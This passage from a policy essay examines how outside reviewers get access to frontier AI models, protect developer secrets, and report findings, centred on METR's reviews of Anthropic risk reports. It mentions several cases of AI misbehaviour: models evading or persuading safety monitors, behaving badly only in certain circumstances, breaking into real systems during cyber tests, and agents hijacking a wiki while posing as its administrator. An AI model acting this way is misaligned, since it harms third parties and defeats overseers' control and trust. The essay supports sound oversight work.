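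The scale would help readers compare reviews, and its costs are modest for companies that spend billions on computing. The main danger is that people will read the level as a safety grade, when a reviewer could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The word "audit" may also overstate the work done at AAL-1, and the authors admit that some other fields wouldn't call such limited work an audit.

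### The developers' case for narrower access

The Frontier Model Forum argues in its 2025 report that companies should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights in particular. The information needed depends on the purpose of the review. A reviewer checking a company's own tests may need to repeat a few of them and read how the company designed them. A reviewer applying new methods needs more time with the model, but may need only a representative version and the existing documents. If a model is far from any dangerous threshold, checking a few important results may be enough.

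The Forum also notes that fully repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that the results may still differ because models don't always give the same answer. It adds that some tests depend on techniques or equipment that a company can't safely share. The Forum wants outside assessors to show that they can protect secrets before they receive any.

The case for basing access on purpose is reasonable. A biologist who checks whether a test measures weapons-related skills does not need the model's weights, and each extra person with access to them adds to the risk of theft. Basing access on purpose also fits the method of working back from a claim.

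If the company decides what the reviewer needs to see, it can leave out a record that the reviewer doesn't know exists. The reviewer then has no grounds to ask for it, much as TÜV Rheinland had little reason for suspicion while it read only what PIP had prepared. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that documents describe how a company designed its safeguards, not how they work in practice, and that a review of methods can't catch mistakes made while running the tests. These are good reasons to give reviewers more than documents.

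Charnock and colleagues argue that other industries have already dealt with concerns about security and staff time. Companies can let reviewers use a model without giving them its weights, close reviewers' accounts automatically when the work ends, and appoint one employee to handle requests. They also argue that because companies already volunteer for outside evaluations, the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. This argument is weaker, because companies have mostly volunteered for narrow access and might not find wider access worthwhile.

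The two positions are compatible if the reviewer first asks only for what the claim requires and can ask for more when something doesn't make sense. Brundage and colleagues propose quick, independent mediation when the two sides disagree about a request. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the reviewer to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This would leave the company some control over its secrets without letting it benefit from withholding them.

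### What reviewers could see in 2026

METR's four-company pilot in February and March had the broadest access to several companies at once. The developers let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave it non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR could therefore compare what it learned from the four competitors.

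Reviewers of a single new model usually had a more specific task and less time. The OpenAI system card for Astra describes a mixture of arrangements:

- Apollo had three days, and could see the chain of thought for two of them. It couldn't see the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of an older model.
- The British institute also had limited time. It tested whether Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but couldn't complete tests of whether Astra would evade monitors while carrying out long tasks.
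- SecureBio received a helpful-only version as well as versions with safeguards. For its tests of ability, OpenAI switched off the filters.

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information may suit minor updates, while a large jump in ability calls for gray-box access and substantial information. They suggest white-box access for a step change, or when the release decision depends on the result. Apollo's three days fell well short of these suggestions and of the 20 business days in the EU code. The testers of Astra's safeguards came closer, since they had gray-box access and long experience with OpenAI's models.

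OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these limits, because readers can use them to judge the results. Agreement between a company and its reviewer is hard to weigh without such details. For example, Anthropic reported in September that METR's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. That agreement is stronger evidence if METR designed its own tests than if it mainly checked Anthropic's reasoning.

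Access can also shrink from one model to the next. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release but not its successor, Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after an earlier incident, which it blamed partly on failures in security controls. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. A pause to fix the security controls would be understandable, but an outside test before release could have checked whether the improvement was real.

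## Protecting secrets while the review is under way

Each additional person who gets access to a developer's secrets could leak them. Protections can reduce this risk, but most also make the review slower, narrower or harder for anyone else to check.

### What could leak, and through whom

A leak of model weights would do the most damage, because the developer can't disable a stolen copy the way it can replace a stolen password, and the thief can run the model indefinitely without its safeguards. Leaked training methods would help a competitor. Hazardous findings, such as a reliable way around a safeguard, are most dangerous before the developer has fixed the problem. Customers' conversations can contain medical or business secrets, and privacy law limits who may see some of these conversations.

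Carelessness alone can cause a leak. In 2025 journalists found that a contractor for Anthropic had left guidance on fine-tuning Anthropic's models in a folder anyone could open. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Thieves may also go after a company's data by attacking its suppliers. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens for a chatbot made by the software firm Salesloft and used them to take large amounts of data from Salesloft's customers. A reviewer with logins at several AI developers would be a similarly attractive target, because one breach could expose all of them.

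Reviewers who work for several developers can also pass on ideas without meaning to. A reviewer who knows that one company has abandoned a training method may steer a rival away from it just by asking different questions.

Courts can demand a reviewer's files as evidence. A contract can't override a court order, so confidentiality agreements usually just require the reviewer to warn the company in time for it to object. An AI developer that shows its lawyers' advice to a private reviewer may lose the right to withhold that advice from opponents in court. Banks keep this right when they show such advice to bank examiners. Government reviewers can also receive public records requests, though the US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets.

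### What the Royal United Services Institute recommends

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published a detailed map of these risks in May 2026. Hurel and colleagues, who wrote it after consulting 39 experts, distinguish seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
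- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that stays open after the review ends

They rated how much each type of access adds to each risk. They judged permission to change a model's internal workings the most dangerous, because an attacker could insert a hidden flaw that affects every later user. Ordinary querying and access to test results had the lowest overall ratings, but a competitor can still use a large number of answers to train a copy of the model, and an attacker can learn from test results which safeguards are weak. Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make every other kind of access riskier.

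The institute recommends that developers, evaluators and governments agree on common names for levels of access and on which level each type of test needs. They should also agree on how to grant, monitor and end access, and on what to do after a breach or a dangerous discovery. Finally, they should share information about real incidents and use it to revise the risk ratings.

These are sensible proposals, but the ratings are expert judgements based mostly on incidents that didn't involve evaluators. A developer can use the ratings to decide where to look for weaknesses, but not to estimate how likely a leak is. Hurel and colleagues also make the developer responsible for every technical protection they list. This is convenient for a small reviewer, but the company under review then builds and controls the environment where its reviewer works.

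### Confidentiality agreements

The simplest protection is a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that defines what is secret, how the reviewer may use and store it, and when the reviewer must return or destroy it. Hurel and colleagues suggest terms specific to AI. The reviewer would promise not to record the model's answers in a way that could help train a copy, and to report any dangerous ability to the developer within a fixed number of hours.

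A confidentiality agreement can cover every kind of secret at little cost, but it deters leaks only through the threat of consequences afterward. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could never compensate a developer for stolen weights, so Brundage and colleagues propose adding professional sanctions for auditors who mishandle information.

Confidentiality agreements can limit whom a reviewer consults. The Boeing panel's agreements, for example, ruled out assistants. A broad agreement could even stop a reviewer from warning the authorities about an urgent danger, so it should name the officials the reviewer may always contact. A duty to destroy all records would prevent anyone from checking the work later. The reviewer could instead leave an encrypted copy with an outside custodian. Agreements between AI developers and their reviewers are rarely public, so readers usually can't tell which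 of these limits a reviewer has accepted.

### Small teams and reading rooms

A reviewer can limit each secret to the few people who need it. Companies do this in merger negotiations, where a "clean team" reads the other side's confidential information and stays out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. Similarly, a person who has studied one AI developer's training methods could stay off reviews of its rivals.

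Splitting the evidence among teams protects commercial secrets well, but the teams can miss connections, as the FAA's offices did with MCAS. At least one senior reviewer should see all the evidence. Small teams are also hard to form when the field has only a few hundred specialists, and export controls may exclude some because of nationality.

In a reading room, reviewers examine documents on the company's premises and can't take copies away, so a break-in to the reviewers' computers would expose little of value. But the reviewers can't use all their usual tools, consult absent colleagues or reread a document after they leave. The company may also be able to see which files they open and guess what they suspect. Long visits, such as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, reduce some of these problems because reviewers have time to go back to a document when an interview raises a new question.

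### Tests that the company runs

Sometimes the company can run a test while the reviewer watches. This suits tests that need special equipment or techniques the company can't safely share, and it means that only people who already have access to the weights and hazardous materials handle them.

A reviewer who watches the tests on a screen loses control over them. The company sees the questions, prepares the model and may have rehearsed. The reviewer can regain some control by choosing at random, on the day, which tests to repeat, but still can't tell from the screen which model is producing the answers.

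### Security requirements for reviewers

A developer can require reviewers to take security training, use physical login keys and let it monitor their accounts for unusual activity. It can also give them company laptops and close their accounts automatically on their last day. These measures protect against both carelessness and theft. In October 2026, AISI, a government reviewer, announced recent security changes to its frontier evaluations and said that work remained.

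Strict security requirements favour large reviewers, since a university group may not be able to afford the same protections as a government institute. A developer that monitors company laptops for leaks can also read the draft criticisms and private test questions that reviewers keep on them, so reviewers need a separate, secure place to write.

### An AI system that reads the records

Some records are too sensitive for any outsider to read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise them instead. For example, a reviewer could ask how many customers had tried to get help with a cyberattack, and receive a number without seeing any conversations.

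*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype of such a system. In one example, a doctor's notes describe a patient's chest pain, and an outsider asks whether the symptoms fit stable angina. The outsider gets an answer without seeing the notes. The language model runs inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into.

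A model can reveal its inputs in its answers even when it runs on a sealed computer. Duddu and He therefore trained the model not to repeat sensitive passages and used a separate monitor to rephrase answers that still revealed too much. They report that leakage was negligible and that the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

A reviewer who relies on such a system can't notice a strange email or an unexplained gap in the minutes unless they think to ask about it. The system may also misread a record. Reviewers could measure how often this happens by planting records with known contents among the real ones. They should also choose the AI model themselves, because otherwise the review might use a developer's own model to assess evidence about that developer.

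### Keeping the test questions from the company

Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares an AI evaluation to an exam, in which a perfect score means little if the student has seen the questions. Test questions can enter a model's training data by accident or through cheating. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of them.

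An evaluator normally sends its questions through the developer's programming interface, where the developer could read them. The developer may promise not to keep a record, but the evaluator has to trust the developer's honesty and competence. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer has handed over a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

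Keeping test questions secret doesn't by itself make a score trustworthy. Trask and colleagues also mention a developer that tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the best one. It could have done the same if the questions had been secret. Secrecy also makes faulty tests harder to find. OpenAI discovered the flaw in its protein-binding test by reading transcripts, which it couldn't have done if the questions and answers had been hidden from it.

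### How sealed hardware can protect both sides

An enclave is technically called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the company operating the computer can't read it. The manufacturer also builds a secret key into the chip. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software loaded into it and signs the hash with that key. In a check called attestation, an outsider verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they expected. They send their data only if the signature is valid and the hashes match.

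Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) turn this into a procedure for testing models in *Attestable Audits*:

1. The auditor agrees on a test program and a set of questions with the regulator.
2. An enclave starts up and proves which software it is running.
3. The auditor sends in the program and questions, and the developer sends in the model weights. Both encrypt what they send, so neither can see the other's material.
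4. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall score.
5. It also publishes a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
6. When people later use the model in an enclave, they can get proof that it is the one that received the score.

In ordinary reviews, outsiders have to take the company's word that it released the model it tested. The last step addresses this weakness, but only if the company also runs the public version in enclaves.

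Schnabl and colleagues tried the procedure on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using Amazon's enclaves and 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The table shows the cost of processing 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
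| Graphics processor without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Most of the overhead came from not using a graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. Schnabl and colleagues give the total overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure compares the two set-ups with no enclave in either. By their prices, running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on the graphics processor. They expected enclaves on graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times.

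Fitting the model into the enclave also required compressing it. The compressed model got 51.4 per cent of the questions right on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the graphics processor. A reviewer would need to check that compression hadn't hidden a dangerous ability.

Both sides must still trust the manufacturer of the hardware, which in this case was Amazon. Security researchers have attacked other makers' enclaves by watching patterns in the encrypted data, interrupting the processor at chosen moments and giving it false information about where its memory was. Running the same test on several makers' enclaves makes a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of them could expose the secrets. Attestation also proves only which program ran, so it does not show that the test was well designed.

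### Trials with Anthropic and Google

In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the British institute worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public biology data in place of real secrets, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run and approving it.

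Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, when it let outsiders test one of its smaller commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on a graphics processor. AVERI tested it with questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve kept by MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also tested the model, using its own questions. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

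Each side also had code to hide, which could have contained instructions to copy the other's secrets. The plan was to let both sides black out parts of their code while software checked that the hidden parts used only approved functions that can't send data out. But Gemini depended on Google code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI went ahead without having all of it checked. Google's own services also verified the enclave, which ran in Google's cloud. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the design intended.

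The trial still shows that a developer and an evaluator can both use real secrets in such a test. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure that enclaves slow its graphics processors by less than 5 per cent, but they don't report their own measurement. They published no scores, so readers can't use the trial to judge Gemini's safety. Nobody has yet tried this kind of test on the many connected processors that the largest models need. For now, legal agreements and code review take more time than the computing. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

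### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a certain hash got 92 per cent on a test, without disclosing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip manufacturer.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow to be practical for testing frontier models. According to Duddu and He, running language models with cryptographic methods, including zero-knowledge proofs, reportedly takes hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds, a 500-token answer would take about 28 hours, and 3,000 such answers would keep one machine busy for more than nine years. The method has no fixed limit on model size, but a larger model means more calculations to prove. It also doesn't hide the reviewer's questions from the developer, who has to run the test to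 produce the proof.

### A sample arrangement for one review

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't give meaningful help with biological weapons, and that the company followed its own release rules. An outside organisation sends a lead reviewer, two biologists and two specialists in company records for three months. They could divide the material as follows.

| Item | Who on the review team sees it | Where | What leaves the room |
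|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody | The developer's servers and an enclave | A hash that identifies the tested version |
| Model version that doesn't refuse requests | The biologists and the lead | Reading room, on company laptops | Scores and a description of the method |
| The reviewers' secret questions | The biologists and the lead | Enclave | The overall score for both sides; encrypted answers for the biologists |
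| Hazardous findings | The biologists and the lead | Reading room | A severity rating; full details only to the developer's biosecurity staff and a named government office |
| Training methods and architecture | The lead and one records specialist, who stay off reviews of rivals for a year | Reading room | Answers to agreed questions, such as whether the model can reason at length without writing it down |
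| Release decisions and incident reports | The lead and both records specialists | Reading room | Dates, totals and notes without customers' names |
| Customers' conversations | Nobody; an AI model that the reviewers chose reads them | A second enclave | The number of harmful requests, with an error rate from planted examples |
| Staff interviews | The lead and one records specialist | A private room, without managers or company lawyers | Notes that don't identify the speaker |

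A security officer from the developer would check the notes before they leave the reading room, against a list of secrets that both sides agreed on at the start. The officer would have one working day for this and couldn't hold back a passage just because it contained criticism. An independent mediator would settle disputes. The full working papers would go to an outside custodian in encrypted form, so that someone else could repeat part of the review later.

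The enclave for the secret questions is the least certain part of this plan, because the model may need more processors than anyone has yet connected in an enclave. If so, the reviewers would have to use the developer's ordinary interface, rely on the developer's promise not to record the questions, and write new ones for the next review.

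## Telling the public what was found

Most people will see only a short public statement about a confidential review. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations in a standard order. Readers also need to know who paid for the review, what the company refused or removed, where it disagreed with the reviewers, and when the conclusions stop applying.

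### A weak statement and a strong one

Suppose the five reviewers in the sample arrangement finish their three months of work, and the developer announces the result in one sentence:

> Independent experts examined our new model before release and agreed that the risk of biological misuse is low.

This could be true even if the experts had seen only a slide presentation. The table uses invented details to show what a better statement might contain.

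| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Claims tested | With the safeguards in use on 1 June, version 4.2 doesn't give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The company followed its release rules for this version. |
| Access | We used the public version and one that doesn't refuse requests, read the release records and interviewed 14 employees. The company turned down our request to fine-tune the model. |
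| Work done | Five reviewers worked for three months. They made 900 independent attempts to get such help from the public version, and none succeeded. The true success rate of similar attempts could still be as high as 1 in 300. |
| Level of assurance | AAL-1. We assumed that the records the company gave us were genuine. |
| Payment and ties | A foundation paid us. One reviewer worked for the company until 2024. |
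| What is missing | The company removed two passages about its filters. We agree with the first removal. The second passage describes a test that a filter failed, and it would make most readers more worried. |
| Disagreements | The company calls the risk very low. We call it low, because a patient novice might get further than our testers did. |
| Expiry | This conclusion lapses on 1 December, or earlier if the company changes the model, loosens a filter or lets customers fine-tune the model. |

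The longer statement describes the same review and is less comforting, but an expert can argue with it. Someone who knows that fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities would see why the refusal matters. The entry on missing passages also states which way the second one would move a reader's opinion. Reviewers can often state this without revealing the secret, and it's more useful than a general assurance that the redactions were reasonable.

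Some statements already include several of these items. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it disclosed that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Readers can tell from this that METR was mostly interpreting the company's data.

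A short statement can still be candid about its limits. In June, METR (2026) gave the earlier Mythos 5 model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that they weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident judgement would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

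Readers might also want to know about reviewers' non-financial ties. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but it covers the whole organisation, so readers can't tell whether it applies to the people who wrote a particular review.

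### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the dangers of its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Among other things, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that any severe misalignment it hadn't noticed was unlikely to be widespread, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

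Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR and published the result on 20 October. They relied only on the private version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic didn't use its right to veto or redact the review. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved the method of an experiment, but changed no conclusions.

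The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of 15 July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself, because the next model may not have the same capability limits. By the time the review came out, its conclusion was more than three months old, and METR had since published its assessment of the newer Mythos 5.1. If METR had based its conclusion on the safeguards rather than on limited capability, readers could have been somewhat more confident that it still held, provided Anthropic hadn't weakened those safeguards.

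*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) explains two of the criticisms. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether its models could evade internal monitoring. METR objected that the benchmark missed some tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and that models had since used such tactics in real incidents. Some of these incidents also fitted a kind of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, in which a model behaves badly only in particular circumstances. METR thought this cast doubt on the whole argument that such cases were rare.

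The private report contained examples of worrying model behaviour, and of how the monitoring had responded, that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

This is some of the best evidence so far for confidential review, because METR could warn the public about a weakness that the public report had hidden. It also supports critics of secrecy, since people who read only Anthropic's version would have overestimated its monitoring. Anthropic may have had a legitimate reason for withholding the examples, because details of how a model got past a monitor could help an attacker.

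METR also recommended that Anthropic have people attack its monitoring system from end to end to look for gaps, and that it consider how AI might undermine the company's own decisions about safety. The first recommendation looks practical, since in a separate project a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

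### What changed after earlier reviews

METR had reviewed three earlier risk arguments by Anthropic. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released METR's review alongside an internal one.

METR had far more information in that pilot than in October 2026. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique and sample test data, and interviewed key employees. It also asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of harmful reasoning that would not be obvious in Anthropic's tests.

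Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, some of them new. The review process seems to have improved the report. But if METR hadn't published the counts, readers would have seen only the final report and might have thought Anthropic's reasoning was that good from the start.

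In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a problem. Similar doubts recurred in October, so the issue had remained open for at least seven months.

The May 2026 review concerned a claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 had chosen "unlikely", the result would have been compatible with a 49 per cent chance.

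Five employees at first gave other answers. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote that an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up, and one didn't answer directly. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

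METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement substantially on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Each review rates the quality of the argument separately from METR's agreement with the claim. This helps here because anyone who heard only that METR agreed would have missed the more important criticism.

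METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, so it prepared an updated review without that criticism. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended that readers use the original. Publishing both is a good practice that other reviewers could copy, because it lets a company fix an error without erasing the record of it.

Other reviewers have had similar arrangements with Anthropic. In July the biosecurity group SecureBio published a pilot review of the company's claims about chemical and biological weapons. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio received the unedited risk report and 110 more pages, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's risk ratings, including that the risk from novel weapons was low, with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic also had the right to veto this review.

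### Who decides what readers may see

A company's right to veto publication matters even if the company never uses it. Reviewers who know about the veto may soften a criticism or leave it out, and readers will see no redaction where this happened. METR said in May that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control over future reviews to redactions.

Anthropic accepted this for some evaluators in October 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬, the team has six people, and Anthropic doesn't normally share customer data, legally privileged advice or details of its models' architecture with them. Anthropic described three tiers of evaluator:

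- Evaluators in the first tier receive only what a narrow study requires and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove information in certain categories, and the evaluators can say publicly whether they think the removals were justified.
- METR's embedded team is in the third tier. It has the same publication rights as the second tier and much wider access.

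Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls in a protected category, so a reviewer who disagrees with a redaction can only complain in public. That may be enough for a company that cares about its reputation, but readers can't judge the complaint unless it is specific. The FDA, by contrast, decides whether a device maker's claim of secrecy is valid.

Reviewers have gradually become more specific about redactions. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment on four matters:

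1. what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much;
2. whether METR agreed with the stated reasons;
3. whether the removals struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
4. whether any of the removed information was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR judged those redactions reasonable. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered the training data. Anthropic had marked each one in the text. METR also persuaded the company to describe in general terms some of the information it had removed about differences between models. In March, METR (2026) commented on five redacted passages and on whether Anthropic had labelled each correctly.

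The on-site assessment of November 2026 was a harder case because it was heavily redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers most need a reviewer's comments on redactions like these, which are also the ones the reviewer can explain least.

A company's formal powers also do not reliably predict how much it will cut. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it, while it removed a great deal from the November assessment. This may be because the material was different. The October reviewers wrote mainly about the quality of an argument and could mention the withheld examples without describing them, whereas in November METR was trying to explain an estimate based on internal data. A review with no redactions can still omit a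 lot, because the reviewers may have left out confidential details themselves.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. Giving the board a copy makes it harder for managers to hide a criticism, although directors also have an interest in the company's success. A regulator with the full text could check whether the company had labelled a criticism as a trade secret, but it would also have another collection of sensitive files to protect.

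### The redaction rules in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

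Companies may not redact a finding just because it is embarrassing, but no outsider has to approve a redaction before publication, and "trade secret" can cover a lot. The five-year rule is useful mainly after something goes wrong, when investigators can compare what the company knew with what it published.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and its redaction rule is much the same. The version they passed in 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

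These rules apply only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law. What a private reviewer may publish about a developer still depends on the contract between them. In California, a large developer must say how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to publish their reports or list what it refused to show them.

### The case for publishing the evidence instead

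Some of the most serious doubts about confidential conclusions come from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes here in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She thinks AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify cleanly, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather reviewers produced new evidence, as scientists do, than certified what companies already claim.

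She gives three reasons for publishing it. Rival companies could learn which safety methods work, which they can't easily do in private for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the reviewers, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast shows what readers lose when they cannot see the evidence. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outside experts might have found an interpretation that both groups had missed. Readers can reasonably trust a competent person to report a simple measurement, but they have less reason to trust an answer that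 depends on difficult judgements by a few people who know each other.

A review can also reassure people more than it should. "METR agreed that the risk was low" is easy to repeat, but few readers will remember why METR reached that conclusion in October. Gyges goes further and argues that calling METR's presence at Anthropic a meaningful check makes real oversight less likely. This may be too harsh, given how critical the October review was, but a government could well postpone a law if it believed someone was already supervising the companies.

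Secrecy can protect a company from embarrassment as well. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. Some of them posed as the site's administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. Whatever its reasons for the delay, an earlier warning could have helped the owners and users of other small websites.

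### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of confidential review can reply that the alternative is often no outside check. Without METR, for instance, the public wouldn't have learned of the weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. This reply is strong when the information is dangerous or valuable to competitors, but it fails if the company could safely have published it and uses the review as an excuse not to.

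Preparing for a review can also uncover problems before the reviewers start. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering records for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It might have discovered the omission anyway, but preparing to show the records to someone else helped. The company couldn't easily have published the records, since they came from hacking tests.

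A back-check by a second reviewer would catch mistakes and dishonesty, but it addresses only part of Cotra's objection. The second reviewer would probably come from the same small field as the first, and rival companies and university scientists would still learn nothing from the evidence.

Better wording can reduce false reassurance among careful readers, but it does little for people who see only the company's advertisement. A reviewer's contract should therefore require the company to include the main limits of any favourable conclusion it quotes. Reviewers should also be free to correct a misleading summary in public.

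These replies justify confidential review as an addition to public disclosure, but not as a substitute for it. Cotra's position is compatible with this. She accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible, and admits that METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

### What should always be public

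Some facts about a review reveal almost nothing that a competitor or criminal could use. They include the reviewer's name, who paid for it, the dates, the versions tested, any access the company refused to give, and the number and type of redactions. The company should publish these even if it ends the review early. Otherwise it could start several reviews and announce only the one that went well.

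The reviewer's overall conclusion should also be public, along with the main reason for it and any disagreement with the company. Bank ratings are kept secret partly for fear of causing a run, but that risk hardly applies to AI developers. A developer might lose customers over a poor review, but those customers are among the people the review is meant to inform.

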